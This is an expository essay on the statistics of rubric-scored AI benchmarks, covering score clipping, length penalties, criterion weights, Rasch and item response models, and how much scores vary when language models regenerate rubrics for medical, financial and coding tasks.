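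Neither formula corrects for a rubric that counts one fault twice. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a conversation about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user early on to call for help and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Two other criteria are worth 7 and 8 points. The response earned only the 7 and took the deduction, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. The same answer with a prompt call for help would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The omission may well deserve a swing of 0.8, but a rubric writer ought to choose that figure deliberately. Under PRBench's guidelines, criteria should not overlap, so that a system isn't penalized twice for one mistake.

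### What to do with scores below zero

Most benchmarks report numbers between 0 and 1, so they need a rule for negative item scores. The usual rule is clipping, which replaces scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1. The result can depend on whether the evaluator clips before or after averaging. Item scores of −0.5 and 1.0 average 0.25, but if the evaluator clips each item first, they become 0 and 1.0 and average 0.50.

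Clipping each item's score at zero before averaging never lowers a benchmark score compared with clipping only the average, and it raises scores most for systems with the worst failures. For example, a system that scores 0.3 on each of two items beats one that scores 1.0 and −0.5 by 0.30 to 0.25 if only the average is clipped, but loses by 0.30 to 0.50 if the items are clipped first.

Published accounts of HealthBench differ on when to clip scores. Akyürek and colleagues and Shi and colleagues average the item scores, including negative ones, and clip only the mean. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company Synduct, describe a procedure that clips the score of each response. They report 0.68 for their own medical assistant, DR. INFO, on the thousand difficult conversations of HealthBench Hard, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If the 0.68 was computed by clipping each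 response and the 0.46 by clipping only the mean, part of the gap comes from the clipping rule. Negative item scores are most likely on hard conversations, so the effect could be larger than a rounding error.

Clipping the mean allows a harmful answer to score below an empty one, but it also lets dangerous advice to one patient cancel good advice to another. Clipping each item prevents that cancellation, but a harmful answer then scores no lower than an empty one.

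*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has 92 questions about lung cancer, with rubrics that an AI agent generated from medical guidelines. It clips each item's score, and also sets the score to zero if the response contains a critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take. This is a defensible safety rule for a single answer, but in the average that zero is only one of 92 scores, and a system can make up for it on other questions.

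Zheng and colleagues apply a cut-off higher up the scale. They argue that an average share rewards scattered points from responses that omit key safety checks or decisions. If a response meets m of the 30 criteria, their alternative gives it

max(0, m − 9) / 21

so it gets nothing for nine criteria, 1/21 for ten and full marks for 30. The choice matters a great deal. Across eleven systems, the ordinary share of criteria met ran from 39.6% to 52.1%, while the thresholded score ran from 17.8% to 32.9%.

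The threshold doesn't necessarily favour dependable systems. A system that meets 15 criteria in each of two cases gets 6/21 for both, an average of 0.29. A system that meets five in the first case and 25 in the second gets 0 and 16/21, an average of 0.38, even though both systems meet half of the criteria overall. Clipping item scores at zero also tends to favour uneven systems. Someone who wants to penalise unevenness needs a different rule, such as reporting the share of cases that fall below the threshold.

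### A charge for length

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a share of requirements can reward padding. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, includes a correction. As the KMed Team at NAVER (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, explains, it changes each item score to

s′ = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, each further thousand characters cost 2.94 points out of 100, and a shorter answer gains. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, likewise makes this adjustment before averaging and clips only the final mean.

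The length adjustment can change which system comes first. In the KMed team's tests without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional by 67.9 to 62.4, but after the adjustment GPT-5.6 Sol led by 59.1 to 57.8. On HealthBench Hard, the team applied a penalty of 7.84 points per thousand characters. Its own model, KMed-31B, fell from first place with 41.9 to third with 25.3, because its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

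This step subtracts a penalty for length, so the score is no longer a share of requirements met, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. On an item with 20 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more criterion offsets the penalty for about 1,700 extra characters at the HealthBench Professional rate, but only about 640 at the HealthBench Hard rate. Whether a clinician would accept either rate depends on clinicians' time, which the formula doesn't measure.

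Still, a score that ignores length doesn't penalize longer answers, and the KMed team found that this matters when a system trains on such scores. It trained a model with rubric rewards in two ways. In one, a judge decided each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted total. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. After 200 steps, the first model met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training and the second met 72.9%, but the first wrote answers about twice as long. On HealthBench Hard, the first model scored 56.2 and the second 50.5 before the length adjustment, but 3.8 and 31.9 after it. The team tentatively suggests that a total keeps rewarding every further criterion met, while a judge's overall mark stops rising once more detail no longer improves the answer.

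### Who sets the weights

The weights in a price index come from records of household spending, but rubric weights are usually the writer's opinion of what matters. That is fine if the writer is also the user. For example, a law firm can write rubrics for its own work, weight them by its own priorities, and get an average that is meaningful to the firm. But a public leaderboard has many users with different priorities, and one set of weights can't match them all.

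PRBench's experts weight every criterion on a common scale. They first choose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points, and a slightly important one gets 1 to 3. Because the levels are defined the same way for every item, the raw weights are at least roughly comparable across items. The scoring formula then divides them by each item's total positive points, so a 10-point criterion counts for a tenth of the score on an item with 100 positive points and a fifth on an item with 50.

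Independent experts later checked whether each PRBench criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This agreement is good evidence for the list of requirements but little evidence for the weights.

In PanCanBench, two oncology fellows draft each rubric independently, a language model merges the drafts, and a third fellow decides the final points. Advice to consult an oncologist is worth 10 of the 44 positive points on a question about vitamin C infusions during chemotherapy, and 5 of 45 on a question about vegan diets. Nearly the same advice therefore accounts for 23% of the positive points on one item and 11% on the other. A doctor could defend the difference, since the infusions can interact with other drugs, but the percentages also depend on how many points the fellows gave to everything else.

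Chen and colleagues criticise HealthBench on these grounds in *GAPS*, arguing that people set its weights "without a transparent rationale". Their own agent sorts positive criteria into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and gives each tier one weight. The tiers give a reason for ranking one criterion above another, but somebody still has to decide how many nice-to-have criteria equal one must-have. Some items also have no must-have criteria while others have as many as 15, so a nice-to-have criterion can make up a much larger share of the score on one item than on another.

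The same questions arise when evaluators combine whole benchmarks. The InclusionMed Collaboration calls its overall score an index and gives each of five medical benchmarks a weight of 20%. Four of them test work for healthcare professionals and one tests healthcare administration, so these areas receive 80% and 20% of the weight. Help for patients and the public receives none, because no benchmark mainly tests it.

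Gemini 4 Argon leads this index with 49.1, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.9. Opus 5.5 leads on the four professional benchmarks combined, so Argon is first because of the administrative benchmark, and giving that benchmark slightly less weight could reverse the order. The Collaboration publishes separate scores for each role and capability, so readers can apply their own weights. GPT-6 Luna, for example, ranks eighth of 22 systems in reasoning but twentieth in agency, which covers tasks that require actions or finished products.

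### Claims beyond the index's own items

A system's average of 50% is a share of what the rubric writers thought desirable, and calling the criteria "requirements" wrongly suggests that a good answer meets all of them. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases, a separate group of physicians found that the answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The physicians who answered may have written briefly or left obvious points unsaid, but even so, most of the criteria can't be things that a competent answer must contain.

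The average score also depends on who writes the rubrics. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a second set of rubrics for their questions, using the same guidelines and sample responses that the oncology fellows had received. Scores were 17.9 points higher on average with the GPT-5 rubrics. The average can still serve as an index as long as nobody compares scores from the two sets or treats either score as the share of everything a patient needs.

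An index can support a claim about new items without assuming any latent ability. If the items are a random sample from a defined set of tasks, and the same procedure produces every rubric, the sample average estimates the average over the whole set, as in an opinion poll. The estimate has a margin of error and applies only to that set of tasks, those rubric writers and that way of scoring.

Benchmark items are rarely a representative sample of the work they cover. Zheng and colleagues tested their cases on three language models and excluded the cases with scores above 50%, so the published range of 39.6% to 52.1% describes cases that had already proved difficult. PRBench's Hard subset consists of the questions with the lowest average scores, and the best result in finance drops from 0.51 on all 600 questions to 0.39 on the hardest 300. Even for the full set, experts chose which questions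 to contribute, based on their own work and their clients' requests. The 0.51 is a fair summary of performance on those 600 questions, but it isn't an estimate for financial work in general.

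## The average as an estimate of underlying ability

An index covers only the requirements on its list, but many people who read a leaderboard want to know something broader, such as which system is better at medicine or financial research. They are treating the verdicts as evidence of a latent ability. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams, expresses this idea in formulas for results that are either right or wrong. The formulas apply to each criterion in a rubric as they do to each question in an exam, because each criterion has its own verdict.

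### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch gave his name to the simplest version. Every system has an ability θ, every criterion has a difficulty b, and the probability that the system meets the criterion is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A system's ability and a criterion's difficulty are both measured in logits. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of meeting any criterion (the chance of meeting it divided by the chance of missing it) by about 2.7.

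The same rise in ability adds different amounts to the chance of meeting different criteria:

| Difficulty of the criterion | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 2 | Gain from 0 to 1 | Gain from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

If all of an item's criteria have difficulty −2, a system whose ability rises from 0 to 1 logit gains about 7 points out of 100 on it. If they all have difficulty 0, it gains 23, about three times as many. The gain per logit also changes along the ability scale. Going from 1 to 2 adds more points than going from 0 to 1 on the hard criteria, and fewer on the others. Linear rescaling of item scores cannot correct for this change.

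If one ability lies behind every verdict, though, unequal units distort the size of the gaps between systems but not their expected order. The more able system is more likely to meet each criterion, so its expected score is higher under any positive weights. In the earlier two-item example, system A won item 1 and system B won item 2. Under the Rasch model, a split like that is due to chance. If it kept appearing in repeated runs, the two systems would differ in a way that a single ability can't describe.

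### Why the count is enough

Under the Rasch model, the number of criteria that a system meets carries all the information about its ability that the verdicts contain. Write y_j for the verdict on criterion j and S for the count. The probability of a whole pattern of verdicts is

P(y) = e^(θS) · e^(−Σ y_j b_j) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b_j))

Only the first factor contains both ability and the verdicts, and the verdicts enter it only through S. Two systems that are graded on the same criteria and meet the same number of them therefore get the same ability estimate, regardless of which ones they met.

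Suppose a system meets exactly one of two criteria, whose difficulties are 0 and 2. The chance that it met the easier one is 88%, whether the system is weak or strong. Knowing which one it met therefore doesn't improve our estimate of its ability.

Truong and Koyejo point out that evaluators who rely on mean scores implicitly assume the Rasch model. Averaging scores from per-item rubrics doesn't quite fit even that model, because the average isn't a count of criteria met. In the earlier example with rubrics of four and 20 criteria, the average put system A ahead, but the Rasch estimate favours system B, which met more criteria in total.

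Averaging by item also wastes information if the aim is to estimate ability. If one item's rubric has four criteria and another's has 20, the four criteria carry half the weight. If all 24 are equally difficult, the average is only about as precise as a score from 13 equally weighted criteria.

### Discrimination and importance

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each criterion:

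P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a criterion of difficulty 0, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the chance of meeting it if its discrimination, a, is 2, but only 0.12 if a is 0.5. A vague criterion such as "is well organised" may have low discrimination because the verdict depends on much besides ability.

Stanford University's *Efficiency*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that the plain count is no longer enough here. A weighted count, Σ a_j·y_j, has to replace it. An expert's weights are therefore ideal for estimating ability only if they happen to be proportional to the discriminations a_j.

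There is no reason why they should be. A doctor may give ten points to "does not recommend a lethal dose" because a mistake could kill someone. If nearly every system meets the criterion, it is almost useless for telling them apart. The usual measure of how much a verdict contributes is its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

With a = 1, a criterion's information is 0.25 when the chance of success is even and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.2 logits for a hundred criteria with even odds and about 1.0 for a hundred with a 99% chance of success. An evaluator who wants an index should keep the lethal-dose criterion and weight it heavily, but one who wants to estimate ability could drop it and lose almost no precision.

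### Linking rubrics through the systems

Two rubrics with no criteria in common can still share a scale if the same systems answer both items. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of a system's odds of meeting a criterion is θ − b. For a criterion on item 1 and another on item 2, the difference between these log-odds is

(θ − b₁) − (θ − b₂) = b₂ − b₁

The system's ability cancels out, leaving the difference between the two difficulties. If a typical system has an 88% chance on the first criterion and a 50% chance on the second, the second is two logits harder, even though nobody compared the two criteria directly. Psychometricians call this common-person linking or equating, and here systems take the place of people.

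In the same way, a criterion's difficulty cancels out when two systems face the same criterion. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo explain that it would let evaluators compare systems that answered different subsets of a benchmark, provided both subsets were already calibrated to one scale.

All this requires a single ability, with the same value θ, to govern performance on both items. The model also requires local independence, meaning that once we know a system's ability, knowing one verdict doesn't help us predict another.

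### When shared systems are not enough

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, make a strong claim for common-person equating. They train chatbots to stop flattering users and dodging questions, and score them on four traits: resistance to flattery, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Each trait has its own criteria and its own Rasch-type model, with extra terms for question difficulty and judge severity. They then average empathy and creativity into a "Peer" score and the other two traits into a "Dignity" score. They argue that the four scales are comparable without further conversion because the same systems, questions and judges appear in every fit.

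The design doesn't guarantee that scores share a zero point across traits, because each fit sets the average difficulty of that trait's own criteria to zero. If every empathy criterion were one logit harder, the fit would still set their average difficulty to zero, and every system's empathy score would drop by one logit.

The units may not match either, because the same systems may differ a lot in one trait and little in another. Among the nine versions of the Qwen3-4B model in the study, empathy scores run from −3.7 to 6.2 and creativity scores from −0.8 to 4.0. The empathy range is about twice as wide, so empathy has more influence on how the Peer score ranks these versions.

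An evaluator could rescale the scores for two traits so that the same systems have the same mean and spread on both. Wang and colleagues consider this conversion unnecessary. It would put the scores into matching units, but it would not make the traits one ability. Across nine versions of Llama-3-8B, the published empathy and creativity scores correlate at about −0.3. These versions aren't a typical sample of systems, because their training methods often improve one trait at another's expense, but they are the systems the study compares.

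This study also estimates a separate ability for every response, but a response that meets all its criteria has no finite Rasch estimate, since a higher θ always fits a perfect record better. Five well-known models met between 69% and 79% of the criteria behind the Peer score, yet their calibrated scores range from 6.2 to 12.1 logits. At 12 logits, a system should almost never miss a criterion of average difficulty. Probably, many responses had perfect records, and their estimates stayed finite only because the fitting procedure penalizes large values. The wider spread of the calibrated scores is therefore weak evidence that they distinguish the models better.

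### Whether there is one ability

Some evidence supports a shared ability, which linking through common systems requires. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for pre-trained models share a strongly aligned latent ability, so a model with a high estimate on one tends to have a high estimate on another. However, its examples include multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, which are much more uniform than open-ended tasks that each have their own rubric.

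The shared ability may also partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed a large set of OpenLLM Leaderboard results and found that standard latent factor models produce a dominant factor that looks like a proxy for model scale. Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so scores on a leaderboard with both will seem to reflect a single ability. The top systems on a rubric benchmark may be much closer in scale, and specific strengths may then account for more of the differences between them.

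Evaluators can check on their own data whether the average reflects a single ability. Truong and Koyejo suggest grouping questions that behave alike statistically, averaging each system's results within each group, and correlating the group averages across systems. Weak or negative correlations between groups mean that the overall average combines different abilities.

Single questions can be checked too. If one ability drives all the answers, success on each question should correlate positively with the total score. Truong and Koyejo describe a study that used this test and related ones to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, including the mathematics set GSM8K. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, for reasons such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. The same test could find faulty criteria in generated rubrics. But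 a criterion that strong systems miss and weak ones meet may be a real requirement that the strong systems neglect, so someone should read it before deleting it.

### Many verdicts on one response

Local independence is plausible for criteria on unrelated items but harder to defend for 20 criteria applied to one response. A system that misreads the question may miss most of them at once, and a long answer may meet several that a short one leaves out. Generated rubrics can also repeat a requirement in different words. If 20 criteria are really ten criteria written twice, the model counts the same information twice, and the true standard error is 41% larger than the reported one.

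The most detailed test of this comes from work on training. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, wanted a better reward than the usual weighted share of criteria for a system that learns from its own responses. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, gives every response its own quality z. The probability that a response meets a criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

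where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which looks much like the Rasch curve. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains the response's verdicts, under the prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

With this curve, a response that meets a hard criterion can get a higher estimate than one that meets an easy criterion instead. Among pairs of responses that had met the same number of criteria, this separated 83.3% on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset.

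To test the model, Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured how often a "met" verdict received a higher predicted probability than a "not met" verdict, so guessing would score 50%. Across four datasets, the full model scored 79.5%. The share of other criteria that the response met, used without a model, scored 69.3%, and the text of the criteria alone scored 74.1%.

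Most of the improvement over the simple share comes from knowing which criteria are hard. When the researchers gave every criterion the same discrimination, the model still scored 79.4%. When they compared different responses on the same criterion, where difficulty can't help, the simple share and the full model both scored 65.8%. The count seems to hold nearly all the usable information about a response's quality, which is close to what the Rasch model implies. But 65.8% is not far above chance, so a response's quality only modestly predicts any single verdict.

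The researchers also split each rubric at random into two halves and ranked the same responses with each half. The rank correlation between the halves was only 0.12 to 0.27 with ordinary points and 0.25 to 0.28 with Rubric Response Theory. The responses in each group came from one model, so they were probably close in quality, and many ties also lowered the figures. Even so, if the criteria shared a strong common quality, the two halves should have agreed more.

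To check local independence, they fitted the model to 48 responses per prompt and looked for links between verdicts that quality couldn't explain. Quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% were more strongly linked than expected, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data with truly independent verdicts. Pairs with very different wording showed almost no excess. Removing near-duplicates from a generated rubric should remove much of the excess dependence.

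This result is less reassuring for a leaderboard, because z in Rubric Response Theory describes a single response. It therefore absorbs anything that raises or lowers all of that response's verdicts together, such as a misread question. A benchmark model with one θ per system has no such term, so a misreading makes the verdicts on that item dependent. As a result, 20 criteria on one item give less evidence about the system than 20 criteria spread across 20 items.

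### A separate quality scale for each rubric

Rubric Response Theory also doesn't put different items on a common scale. Yazdani and colleagues note that multiplying every quality and difficulty by the same number, and dividing the discriminations by it, leaves every probability unchanged. The prior and a mild pull of the discriminations towards one fix the scale. The prior also sets average quality to zero for every rubric, so if a system does badly on an item, the model can fit this with a higher difficulty for the criteria and leave the average quality of the responses unchanged.

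This isn't a problem in training because the algorithm compares only responses to the same prompt. It would be a problem if z were averaged over items to rank systems. A quality of 1 on a simple factual question would count the same as a quality of 1 on a long report only because both rubrics have the same prior. Comparing them properly would require further assumptions, such as that each system has a single ability across all items.

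*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), a study of search engines, shows how much a missing link between scales can matter. A language model compared documents that might answer a query. Comparisons within one query give each document a score, but every query has its own zero and unit, much as items with separate rubrics do. The model also checked each document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, from being on topic to treating the topic in depth. The researchers used these shared criteria to estimate how far to shift and stretch each query's scores.

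The stretch factor ran from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries, so the original units differed about threefold. The conversion raised the correlation between a query's average score and the average grade that people gave its documents from 0.54 to 0.80. Schmidt and colleagues were converting scores from comparisons, so the units of rubric scores may be more or less uneven than these. But their figures show that evaluators can't assume separately built scales have similar units. Ordinary per-item rubrics have no shared criteria to link their scales, so the only link is the systems being scored.

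### Selecting criteria by information

Item response models can also help decide which criteria to keep. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from the companies FinStep and StepFun, starts with a large pool of generated criteria and reduces it in two steps.

In the first step, they remove criteria that judges can't apply consistently. If all the judges agree on n of the N responses to which they apply a criterion, its measurability score is

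(n + 1) / (N + 2)

The strictest version of the filter keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. With 15 systems, that requires all the judges to agree on at least 13 responses. With six systems, it requires agreement on all six, so the threshold is harder to meet on a small leaderboard.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority and the human verdicts from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The remaining verdicts are better, but the filter achieves this by dropping criteria. On one set of financial tasks, it kept 286 of 624. An index built from those 286 leaves out whatever the other 338 required, which may include the subtler parts of the work.

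Agreement among judges also doesn't prove that they are right. On the legal tasks, a criterion's measurability correlated at only 0.127 with its agreement with human verdicts. The language models judged the criterion met in 56% to 63% of their verdicts, compared with 47% for the human experts.

The second step selects criteria by Fisher information, each time adding the criterion that contributes most at ability levels where the chosen set still provides little information. To test this, Chen and colleagues split the criteria at random, selected from one half, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from the other half. On decision-support tasks in the benchmark FinResearchBench, 49 selected criteria were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On tasks that involve reasoning from evidence, 28 selected criteria were enough, compared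 with 51 chosen at random.

These savings are useful, but they show only that a short list can reproduce the ranking from a longer one. If both halves of the pool reward the wrong qualities, the short list will too. The method also assigns no information value to a criterion that all systems meet or all miss, so it would drop a safety requirement that every current system satisfies.

The number of systems limits how well a criterion's difficulty and discrimination can be estimated, and adding criteria doesn't remove that limit. Each system contributes one consensus verdict per criterion, so with six systems the model has to estimate both values from six yes-or-no results. Chen and colleagues used prior assumptions to keep the estimates stable. Even so, in five of six datasets, a model with equal discriminations scored better on both of the standard measures they used to weigh fit against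 complexity.

They therefore draw modest conclusions about the systems. They could separate 15 systems into four tiers on one set of financial tasks and six on the other, but found only one or two tiers in the datasets with six systems. They didn't complete tests for local dependence or for several abilities, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the reported intervals.

### Whether a good fit shows that there is a quantity

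Psychometricians disagree about what to do when data don't fit the Rasch model. In Truong and Koyejo's account, Rasch's followers treat the model as a requirement for measurement. They hold that comparisons between systems should not depend on the choice of criteria, and that the test designer should remove any criterion that breaks this rule because it doesn't measure the same thing as the others. The opposing camp thinks a model should describe the data. If some criteria discriminate better than others, its members would estimate by how much and keep them all.

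For generated rubrics, the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer the more complex model. Separate discriminations added only 0.1 points to verdict prediction in Yazdani and colleagues' main test, and small leaderboards can't estimate them well. But the Rasch school's remedy may remove a requirement that patients need, which is a problem for anyone who also wants an index.

The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection that applies to both camps. He argues that whether an attribute is quantitative, so that one difference in it can equal another, is an empirical question, and that psychometricians have mostly assumed the answer. A model that fits the verdicts doesn't establish that the underlying ability is quantitative.

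The formula itself shows the difficulty. If we replace θ with A = e^θ and b with B = e^b, the Rasch model becomes

P = A / (A + B)

This version gives the same probabilities as the first, so it fits any set of verdicts equally well. Three systems with abilities 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale are evenly spaced, but on the second scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. We can't tell from the verdicts which spacing is the true one, or whether there is a true one.

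Michell also drew attention to the role of error. If luck played no part, every system would meet all the criteria below its ability and none above it. The verdicts would then give only the order of the systems and criteria, not the distances between them. The Rasch model gets those distances from how often the results depart from that perfect order. It would be strange if making a test more exact destroyed the quantity it was supposed to measure.

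Some defenders of the model reply that it is a probabilistic form of additive conjoint measurement, because the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty. But a good overall fit doesn't test every condition that conjoint measurement requires.

Logits can be useful without an answer to Michell. If the model also fits new criteria, a system one logit ahead of another has about 2.7 times the odds of meeting each of them, and evaluators can check that prediction. But even if the prediction is correct, they can't conclude that equal gaps in logits are equal differences in ability.

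## How much scores change when rubrics are generated again

An index and an ability estimate both depend on which criteria the rubrics contain. If a language model writes an item's rubric twice, the two lists of criteria will usually differ, and the same response can get a different score under each. This regeneration variance limits what can be concluded from a single item score. Its effect on a benchmark number depends on how much of it averaging removes.

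The most detailed measurements come from Gerek and colleagues, whose rubrics for coding tasks came up earlier.

### How an agent writes a coding rubric

Gerek and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from twelve Python projects. A submitted patch resolves a task if it passes all the tests the benchmark designates for that task. They wanted a score for projects where such tests may not exist, so they adapted a method from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which used rubrics to pick the best of 16 patches for the same task.

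The agent that writes the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explores a copy of the project from just before the official fix. The copy has no version history, so the agent can't look up the solution there. It gets the problem description, instructions for writing criteria, and a target length:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

N is the number of criteria, and L is the number of lines the official fix (the reference patch) changes. The agent gets no other information about the patch. For a typical fix of seven lines, the target is nine criteria.

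Each criterion describes one property that a reader can check from the problem description and the patch alone, and has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The criteria cover which parts of the code the patch edits, whether it meets the requirements in the description, whether it leaves everything else intact, and how the changed code should behave when it runs. The agent is instructed to avoid criteria that a correct patch could fail just by solving the problem differently.

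The judge, GPT-5.4, checks each patch against all its criteria in one call, without seeing the weights or the rest of the project. The item score is the usual weighted share of criteria met.

### A rubric as a sample of requirements

Gerek and colleagues also define what the score is meant to estimate, which is the weighted share of a task's requirement population that a patch satisfies. This population contains every property that the task demands of a patch and that a reader can check from the description and the patch. Each requirement has the weight that a maintainer who knows the project would give it.

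The ten or so criteria in a rubric are a sample from a larger population of possible criteria that nobody writes out in full, much as exam questions are a sample from a syllabus. A score can be wrong because the rubric doesn't match that population (item-sampling error, where "item" means a criterion, not a task) or because the judge makes mistakes in applying the criteria (rating error).

The cases that Gerek and colleagues examined include examples of both:

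- **A missing requirement.** One patch for the astronomy library Astropy contained a stray line that stopped a module from loading. It still scored 0.943, because none of the criteria about the code's behaviour checked for valid syntax.
- **A criterion that doesn't belong.** In a task from the web framework Django, two criteria described the mechanism that the reference patch used, although the task didn't require it.
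- **A wrong verdict.** Another Django task needed a change to one setting. Four patches made exactly that change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

Regenerating a rubric changes the sample of items, so it shows part of the item-sampling error, while judging a patch again under the same rubric shows part of the rating error.

### Three rubrics for each task

Gerek and colleagues separately measured how much scores vary when the judge repeats its scoring and when the rubric is generated again. They used 100 tasks, 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 56 from other projects. For each task they took four patches: the reference patch and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring patches that systems had submitted. The judge scored each patch five times under a fixed rubric. The agent also wrote three rubrics from scratch for each task, using the same model and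 instructions each time, and the judge scored each patch five times under each rubric.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of the four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks on which the order stayed exactly the same | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

The standard deviation of scores is four times as large between rubrics as within one, so the variance is about 16 times as large. The judge adds very little to the between-rubric figure, because that figure is calculated from averages of five judgements.

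Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.74 means about 13% of pairs swap places, compared with 2% at 0.96. The last row understates the contrast because the 63 tasks kept their order across all five runs, while the other figures compare only two rubrics at a time.

These four patches were a fairly easy test because they were chosen to differ in score. The researchers also scored all 1,451 labelled patches that fifteen systems had submitted for the 100 tasks, and the average change of 0.11 mentioned earlier comes from this larger set. Tau was lower for this set, between 0.67 and 0.68, so about one in six pairs of patches changed order.

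The three sets of rubrics were similar in form. Each set averaged 10.4 or 10.5 criteria per rubric, and the share of weight given to each type of criterion differed by at most half a percentage point between sets. A developer who checks only that new rubrics have the same length and balance as the old ones would miss nearly all of this variation.

The agent seems to find many of the same requirements each time. If it drew ten equally weighted criteria at random from a large pool, the score of a patch that satisfies 80% of the pool would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The measured standard deviation is lower, at 0.081, although part of the difference is because scores near the top of the scale vary less.

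Overlap also helps explain why these rankings agree much better than those Yazdani and colleagues got from random halves of a rubric, since two halves usually share no criteria.

### Stable totals, unstable tasks

Results averaged over many tasks changed much less. For each task with both passing and failing patches, Gerek and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUROC over 77 tasks was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 for the three sets of rubrics, and the differences were within the margin of error.

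However, different sets of rubrics did not always work well on the same tasks. The correlation between tasks' AUROCs under one set and under another was only 0.58 to 0.74. When the agent writes the rubrics again, one task's rubric can get worse while another's gets better, and the average hardly changes.

Longer rubrics didn't help much. In an earlier comparison on the 44 Sphinx tasks, rubrics with about 23 criteria had an AUROC of 0.754, and rubrics with about ten had 0.751. The extra criteria probably repeated earlier ones or concerned minor points, since doubling the number of independent, equally useful criteria should have made the scores noticeably more precise.

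The strongest result in favor of averaging is that the fifteen systems rank in nearly the same order by the scores of their failing patches as by the share of tasks they solved. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.968, and 0.914 on 42 tasks that every system failed. Gerek and colleagues left out passing patches because these score higher, and including them would make a system's average mostly reflect how many tasks it solves.

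This is good evidence that average scores carry information about systems even when individual scores are noisy. But the systems solved between 25% and 79% of the tasks they attempted, so most were far apart, and the test gives little evidence about whether average scores can correctly order two systems one point apart. The 0.968 also measures only how well scores from one set of rubrics agree with an outside measure. The researchers didn't rank the systems again under the other two sets.

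Gerek and colleagues compare only rankings, not score levels, between sets of generated rubrics, in line with their warning that raw scores are comparable only under the same rubric. A benchmark that follows this advice has to store its rubrics and use them for every system, including those added later.

### What averaging removes

A simple model shows why totals can be stable when item scores are not. Suppose a response's score on item i differs from the true value by

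β + ε_i

where β is an error that all of the generator's rubrics share, and ε_i is an error specific to the rubric for item i. If the item-specific errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error of the average over n items is β plus a random part with standard deviation

σ / √n

With σ = 0.081 and n = 100, the random part is about 0.008, or less than one point out of 100. The shared error β stays the same size however many items there are.

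The table adds an invented shared error of 0.03 to the measured 0.081. It is only an illustration, because Gerek and colleagues didn't measure the shared error or how errors on different tasks are related.

| Number of items | Random part | Typical total error with a shared error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.086 |
| 25 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.004 | 0.030 |

Going from 100 to 400 items costs four times as much and removes almost none of the total error.

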